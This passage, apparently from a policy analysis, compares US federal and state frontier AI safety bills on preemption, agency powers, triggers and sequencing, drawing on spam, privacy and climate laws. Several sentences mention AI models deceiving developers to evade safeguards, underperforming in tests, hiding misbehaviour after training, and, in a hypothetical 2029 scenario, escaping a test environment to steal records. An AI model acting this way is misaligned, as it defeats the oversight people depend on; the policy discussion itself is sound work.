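|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
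| Take It Down Act (2025) | Removal duty and a crime | No specific power | No | None | None | DMCA safe harbors |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publishing and reporting duties | Very limited | Only for employees, over retaliation | State law | None | COPPA |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Publishing and reporting duties | State financial regulator | No | State law | None | COPPA |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | The same kinds of duty, plus audits | No explicit power over audit standards | No | State law | None | COPPA; DMCA for the audit clause |
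| Moratorium (struck out 2025) | Ban on state AI laws | None | No | Almost total | Ten years in the House version | Internet tax ban |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Duties, audits, verifiers | Commerce Department | None new | Ceiling on model development rules | Three years, for the limits on states only | Credit reporting limits |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Duties, audits, verifiers, emergency orders | Commerce Department, but thresholds can only rise | No | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk rules | None | CAN-SPAM for preemption |
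| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care, power to block releases | Not published | Not published | Overrides state AI laws | Not published | None close |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | Government standards and testing | Commerce Department | Liability to people harmed | Floor | None announced | Telephone law |

### What the next Congress inherits

None of the federal frontier bills is close to passage. By September the original FRONTIER Act had only been referred to two House committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Unless Congress acts this month, the sponsors of all these bills will have to reintroduce them in January.

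Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a broad ceiling on state laws less likely than it was in June but does not rule one out. A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and the administration has wanted to override state AI laws since at least December 2025. Preemption is the concession Republican negotiators and the industry are most likely to ask for. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan has said the two are still talking, according to Hashim and colleagues.

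The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress agreed quickly and passed it in the middle of 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until about the end of 2028. Until then, the three state laws would be the main binding rules on how frontier developers in the United States manage catastrophic risk.

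## In what order to pass AI safety laws

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as one whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials since April. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock argued that, whether or not the decision was wise, officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and the company got no due process. The three state laws on frontier AI could not have been used instead, because none lets a state suspend a model.

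That is a good argument for passing some federal law soon, but people who are equally worried about AI disagree about what the law should contain and what Congress should give up to get it.

### Four views of the first step

Bullock favors passing a modest federal law now, provided that its requirements for audits, safety plans and incident reports replace only the corresponding state ones and the states keep their other powers. An imperfect statute that starts building an agency's expertise now may be worth more than a better one passed three years later, even if only later officials make full use of it.

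The older statutes give this argument some support. The FCC declined to create a do-not-call list in 1992, but it still had the power in 2003 and used it to extend the FTC's registry to banks and airlines. A statutory power may also go unused, as the FTC's power to create an email registry has for almost 23 years. But an administration can quickly end a program that has no statute behind it. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up under an executive order to investigate major hacks. The next administration dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of telephone companies.

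Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, would accept a single national rulebook only if it included enforceable duties of care, risk assessments, incident reporting, and a way to keep dangerous systems offline, and preserved state authority over matters such as child welfare (Carson, 2025, *A New Section 230*). If Congress lets an industry grow powerful without accountability, Carson argues, "the political will to address its harms later will fail to materialize". Relief from state law is the main thing AI companies want from Congress, so if Congress grants it in exchange for a weak rule, it will have little left to offer for a strong one.

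Coyne argues for letting the states legislate first. Before CAN-SPAM, the states had tried many rules on junk email, and 26 states let recipients sue. States are now experimenting with AI laws in much the same way, and they can also correct their mistakes. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. The governor who signed it had doubts, the legislature delayed it, and the state has since replaced it with lighter requirements. By September 2025, no other state had copied the original.

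The White House wants one national rule passed early. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Coyne reports that OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce have warned of a "patchwork" of state laws. Ron Wyden, a sponsor of CAN-SPAM, said on the Senate floor that for email "a state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense".

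There is a sound economic argument for a single rule on how to build AI models. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a developer spends an enormous sum on one model and then sells much the same product everywhere, so the savings from a single rule would outweigh the benefits of local variation. The argument is much weaker for laws on how businesses such as landlords and insurers use AI, which make up most state AI laws. In 2025 they judged that conflicting state rules on model development were a plausible threat but had not yet appeared. The three frontier laws passed since then are similar enough that a company can meet all their reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. Following the strictest rule would no longer be enough if one state required what another forbade, or if ten states each required a different audit.

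### Testing the historical arguments

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from the past century that Congress usually replaces the state laws it preempts and does not have to fix the boundary between state and federal power all at once. They add that Congress cannot impose a moratorium by simply forbidding states to legislate in a field. It has to regulate the private parties involved. The Supreme Court took this position in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), but it accepted the 1978 law that barred states from regulating airline fares, reasoning that the law gave airlines a federal right. Congress could probably write an AI moratorium the same way.

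The older statutes support the first lesson, but replacing state laws did not always help the public. Congress replaced California's email rule with a weaker one, and it ended state taxes on internet access without replacing them.

The second lesson is also accurate, but the later stages mostly moved power away from the states. Congress made its temporary limits on state internet taxes and credit reporting laws permanent, and expanded the credit reporting limits at the same time. It made only small concessions to the states, letting them tax internet phone calls in 2004 and prosecute some sex-trafficking cases against websites in 2018. A legislator who accepts a broad ceiling on state AI laws now should not count on a later Congress to narrow it.

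By contrast, Congress can add a ceiling quickly, as it did in response to Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food, when no other state had a similar law in force. If states did impose unworkable duties on AI developers, a well-organized industry could ask Congress for the same treatment. This difference is a good reason to wait before preempting. The drawback of waiting is that agreement is easiest before state rules become entrenched, as Fu and Phillips-Robins find.

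Coyne's comparison with spam is strongest on timing. Congress acted just as the strictest state law was about to take effect, and marketers complained about conflicting state rules only once some of those rules became costly. The comparison is weaker on results, because no state law could have stopped forged mail from abroad, and Coyne accepts that the states would not have found a perfect answer. The developers that train the largest AI models are few, rich and easy to find, so state law can do more to regulate them than it could to regulate spammers.

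Coyne also argues that the groups campaigning against spam dispersed after 2003, and that their more ambitious ideas were lost as a result. That may be true, but better filters were also reducing public annoyance at the time. Public pressure over AI could fade too, for a more worrying reason. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if developers train a model against the misbehavior they catch, the misbehavior that remains may be harder to catch. Visible failures could then become rarer without the danger decreasing.

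Carson's comparison with Section 230 fits some proposals much better than others. A ban on state AI laws that exempts laws of general application, as every major federal version has tried to do, would let an injured person bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. Section 230 often blocks such claims. The ban would limit compensation less than Section 230 does, but it would do more to stop legislatures from preventing injuries.

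The comparison with Section 230 is more useful as a warning about courts. Judges could read a phrase such as "new substantive obligations" in the FRONTIER Act broadly, as the court in *Zeran* read "publisher". Carson's pessimistic prediction about political will has held up less well. Congress left Section 230 almost untouched, but House proposals on frontier AI became much stricter in the 14 months after Carson wrote. No federal preemption was in force during that time, so the change supports Carson's advice to refuse a weak bargain more than it supports the prediction.

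### What climate policy adds

The eight statutes include few cases where a modest law led Congress to pass a stricter one, but climate policy has better examples. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) observed that most economists would start with a price on carbon, but leaders such as California and the European Union began with support for clean energy and priced carbon later. The early support made clean technology cheaper and built up an industry whose companies and workers stood to gain from stricter rules.

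Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) developed the idea in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, using Germany and California as cases. They asked which barriers keep a government from adopting a strict policy at a given time, such as high costs, opposition from those who would lose, or weak institutions, and which earlier measures would lower them. Germany required grid operators to buy renewable power at guaranteed prices, and the renewable share of its electricity rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to about 36 percent in 2017. In 2002 California required utilities to get 20 percent of their power from renewable sources by 2017. It later raised the target to 33 percent by 2020, then to 50 percent and finally 60 percent by 2030. Its market in emission permits began in 2013, eleven years after it set the first target.

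Both studies mainly cover places that succeeded, so they can explain how a ratchet works but not how often modest climate laws fail to lead to stronger ones. Meckling and colleagues also warn about excess profits and lock-in. By 2017, German households were paying almost 7 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for renewable subsidies, and producers who had won generous terms did not want to lose them.

Legislators choosing which AI safety law to pass first should consider whom it would strengthen, because those groups can push for or against later laws. Clean-energy subsidies created an industry that wanted more climate policy, while Section 230 and the DMCA strengthened companies that wanted no further change, and CAN-SPAM strengthened marketers who felt the same way. A law requiring independent audits would create audit firms, and a law funding government testing would create expert officials. Both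 groups would have reasons to ask for further legislation, but auditors would depend on developers for their income, so they would be less likely to lobby against developers than solar companies are to lobby against coal. A law that only requires companies to publish documents would create hardly any new constituency.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found evidence for the opposite worry in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. The mild measure they tested was a green-energy default, which enrolls households in renewable electricity unless they opt out. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, introducing the default reduced support for a carbon tax. The researchers suggest that the default gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little it would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax,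 the effect disappeared, and support for the default did not fall.

These experiments measured opinions, not votes in Congress, and an incident-reporting law is a less obvious substitute for a safety standard than a nudge is for a tax. Still, the finding gives some support to Senator Cantwell's fear that a weak children's safety bill with a good title would make people think the problem had been solved. It also suggests that sponsors of a transparency law should take the easy precaution of saying plainly that the law makes risks easier to see but does not make any model safe.

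### Floor, ceiling or waiver

A floor is the safer choice for anyone who expects to need stricter rules, because states can act while Congress is deadlocked, as Florida did on automated sales texts. But a floor gives the industry little reason to support the bill. Car makers and food companies accepted federal rules because they wanted relief from state rules.

A ceiling can be worth that drawback if the federal rule is tough and the ceiling covers no more than the rule does. The nutrition labeling law met the first condition. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have failed the second, because its ceiling covered developers that had no federal duties.

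The Clean Air Act offers a middle way, a waiver that lets California set stricter vehicle-emissions rules than the federal ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that the industry adapted to two standards, though not to more. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's rules if they copied them exactly and gave car makers two years' notice, and more than a dozen have done so. The 1977 change is a rare case of Congress returning some authority to the states.

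The waiver has pushed national policy forward. California adopted limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2004, and in 2009 the Obama administration agreed with the state and the car makers on a national program. But California's waivers have depended on who holds power in Washington. The Environmental Protection Agency refused the greenhouse gas waiver in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew part of California's authority in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three newer waivers, including the one behind California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars, and California sued.

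An AI version could let one state, most naturally California, write stricter rules for frontier developers and let other states adopt identical ones, so companies would face at most two sets of rules. The law would have to say that a waiver takes effect unless the agency proves a specific defect within a fixed period. Otherwise, the agency could block a state for years by delaying its answer. Congress could still vote against any such arrangement, as California found.

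### Agency powers and triggers

Agencies had rulemaking authority in all but one of the cases where an agency or Congress made a statute substantially stricter. The FTC's handling of email shows that this authority is not enough, and it works best if the agency has to use it. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists three sets of rules that the July FRONTIER Act put on 180-day deadlines. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill provided no money, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary in charge of the rules without Senate confirmation. A hostile or uninterested administration could meet every deadline with a weak rule. The argument for agency power is therefore strongest when states can also act.

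Drafters also have to decide which companies and models a law covers. Most frontier laws use computing power because a company can measure it before training begins, but it is a poor stand-in for danger and becomes a worse one over time. A capability trigger, such as whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, is closer to what lawmakers care about and would probably age better, as the telephone law's "artificial" voice did. But someone has to test for the capability, and a model may perform worse in a test than in use. A sensible law might use computing power to decide which models the government tests, and capability to decide which developers have heavier duties.

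Incident triggers are the hardest to argue with because something has already gone wrong, but they can come too late. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring reports of some events that hurt nobody, such as a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. It allows emergency orders only when there is an imminent risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the official who received the reports could not demand documents or compel testimony. In aviation, one system collects confidential reports of near misses, and a separate board with subpoena power investigates crashes. If an AI law copied only the reporting system, the government would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

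Congress could also have the first law impose stricter duties automatically when a specified event occurs. This avoids a second vote, the step that most often failed in the older cases. A later Congress could still change the law. Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws for genetically modified food that would take effect once enough other states had passed similar ones, but Congress displaced state labeling laws in 2016.

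### Expiry dates and court rulings

Laws have the best record when their limits on states expire but companies' duties are permanent. In credit reporting, this design led to new consumer rights in 2003. When a law limited states but put no duties on internet providers, the expiry date led only to extensions. If only the duties expired, the industry could simply wait for them to end. If both expired together, each side would have something to lose, but disputes about other subjects could cause short renewals and lapses, as happened with the cybersecurity information law.

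Courts can also strike down one half of a legislative bargain and leave the other in force. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing in the July FRONTIER Act tied its limits on the states to its federal duties. If a judge struck down the publishing requirements on free speech grounds, the states might still be barred from replacing them. This outcome is not certain, because a court would first ask what Congress would have wanted. But Section 230 outlived the indecency rules passed with it in much the same way. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the limits on the states if the federal duties are struck down.

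### Private suits and industry standards

Private lawsuits kept the telephone law enforced when agencies were busy or unwilling. Coyne points out that Congress denied recipients the right to sue under CAN-SPAM and gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce it. The telephone law's approach is hard to apply to a transparency law, because no particular person is injured when a developer publishes a vague safety plan. If any citizen could claim a fixed sum for each defect, the suits would probably resemble the worst telephone cases. Lawsuits make more sense for people whom a model harms and for employees punished for reporting a danger. A cap on damages would answer part of the industry's objection.

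Transparency laws also rely on standards that do not yet exist, especially for audits. To avoid a stalemate like the one over the DMCA's technical measures, Congress could give the industry a year or two to propose audit standards, then require the agency to write its own if the proposals are inadequate. But if the agency acts too early, it could require a testing method before researchers know whether it works.

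### One transparency law in two designs

Suppose Congress passes a transparency law that takes effect on January 1, 2028. The law requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety plan and to report serious incidents involving its released models within 72 hours.

In the fixed design, the statute sets the computing threshold and the list of incidents, and states may never add requirements on these subjects for developers of any size. The adjustable design starts with the same duties, but the Commerce Department must review the threshold and the list every year and publish its reasons for changing them or leaving them alone. The limits on the states are the same but end on December 31, 2030, while the duties continue.

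When the law takes effect, a developer needs 10²⁷ operations to train a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without help. That figure then falls by two thirds every year. The drafters expected it to halve every two years, which would have left it at about 1.8 × 10²⁶ at the end of 2032, still above the threshold.

In 2028 nobody could tell the two designs apart, because the same companies publish much the same plans under both. California and New York already required most of those plans.

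In 2029 a model that a company uses only internally escapes its test environment and steals records from a supplier. Neither version of the law requires a report, because the company has not released the model. Under the adjustable design, the Commerce Department adds internal models to the list at its next review. Under the fixed design, Congress would have to amend the statute. Several state legislatures draft bills, but the ceiling blocks them. The adjustable design also has a ceiling at this stage, so if the Commerce Department did nothing, the same gap would remain until 2031.

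In the spring of 2030, a small company trains a model with the same hacking ability using 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the fixed design, the company has no duty to publish a plan or report anything, and no state can impose one. Under the adjustable design, the department can lower the threshold, but it may learn about the model late because the company had no reason to register it.

By the autumn of 2030, the developers covered by the adjustable law want to keep states from legislating, which requires a new federal law. If advocates are organized, Congress might extend the limits on state laws for three years in return for outside audits, a trade like the one it made with lenders in 2003. Or it might add a one-year extension to a spending bill and ask for nothing in return, as it did with the internet tax ban. If it does neither, states can legislate from January 2031, and developers may face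 several different audit rules by 2032.

At the end of 2032, a developer needs only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to reach the same hacking ability, about a twenty-fourth of the original threshold. Under the fixed design, the largest companies still publish their plans every year, so the law appears to be working, but it doesn't cover the companies that have caught up with the abilities of 2028.

The adjustable design would be harder to pass, and businesses could reasonably complain that its rules were unpredictable. The choice in 2027 might therefore be between the fixed design and no federal law. The fixed design would add little in 2028, because three states already require similar plans, and from 2029 it would prevent states from repairing the gaps. In this example, no federal law would be better, as long as some states did repair them. But if the fixed design set a minimum that states could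 exceed, rather than a maximum, it would be better than no federal law, even without any new power for the Commerce Department.

### Where speed makes the old cases a poor guide

The example's arithmetic is invented, but the older statutes had nothing like it. The autodialer definition took about three decades to become a serious problem. The FTC's last revision of the COPPA rule took about seven years, from the start of the review to the main compliance date. An AI rule revised that slowly would probably be useless by the time it took effect, so counting COPPA as a success for rulemaking may give agencies too much credit.

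Politics has also moved faster on AI than in most of the older cases. The FRONTIER Act went from draft to bill in seven weeks. Less than four months later, Representative Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, outlined a revision that would leave states free to go further, and Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer promised a separate bill that would set a floor. Beyer said recent incidents and expert warnings had made the task urgent. If serious AI incidents continue, Congress may get more chances to revise its law than it gave itself on email or children's privacy, which weakens the argument for holding out for a strong law. Those incidents could also produce a hurried law with a broad ceiling, as one state's food labeling requirement did.

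The speed of AI development also weakens the case for state experiments. Florida needed about two years to pass a telephone law, see its effects and correct it. If a state tried an audit rule on the models of 2027, developers might be training quite different systems by the time it published its findings. A three-year bar on state internet taxes was short, but a three-year bar on AI safety laws could cover several generations of models.

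Most of the older laws also dealt with harms that society could withstand while Congress deliberated. Congress passed new laws after airline crashes and the Equifax breach. Legislating after an accident is tolerable when the next one will be about as bad as the last, but it is a poor plan for an event that kills thousands of people. The first AI law should therefore include some powers, such as the power to stop a dangerous model, even if officials rarely use them.

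Those powers need the same scrutiny as a federal limit on state laws. According to its sponsors' summary, the July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have protected companies from the kind of improvised order that Anthropic received in June 2026. But if the drafters had defined the risk too narrowly, officials could not have used another law to restrict a model on those grounds until Congress acted.
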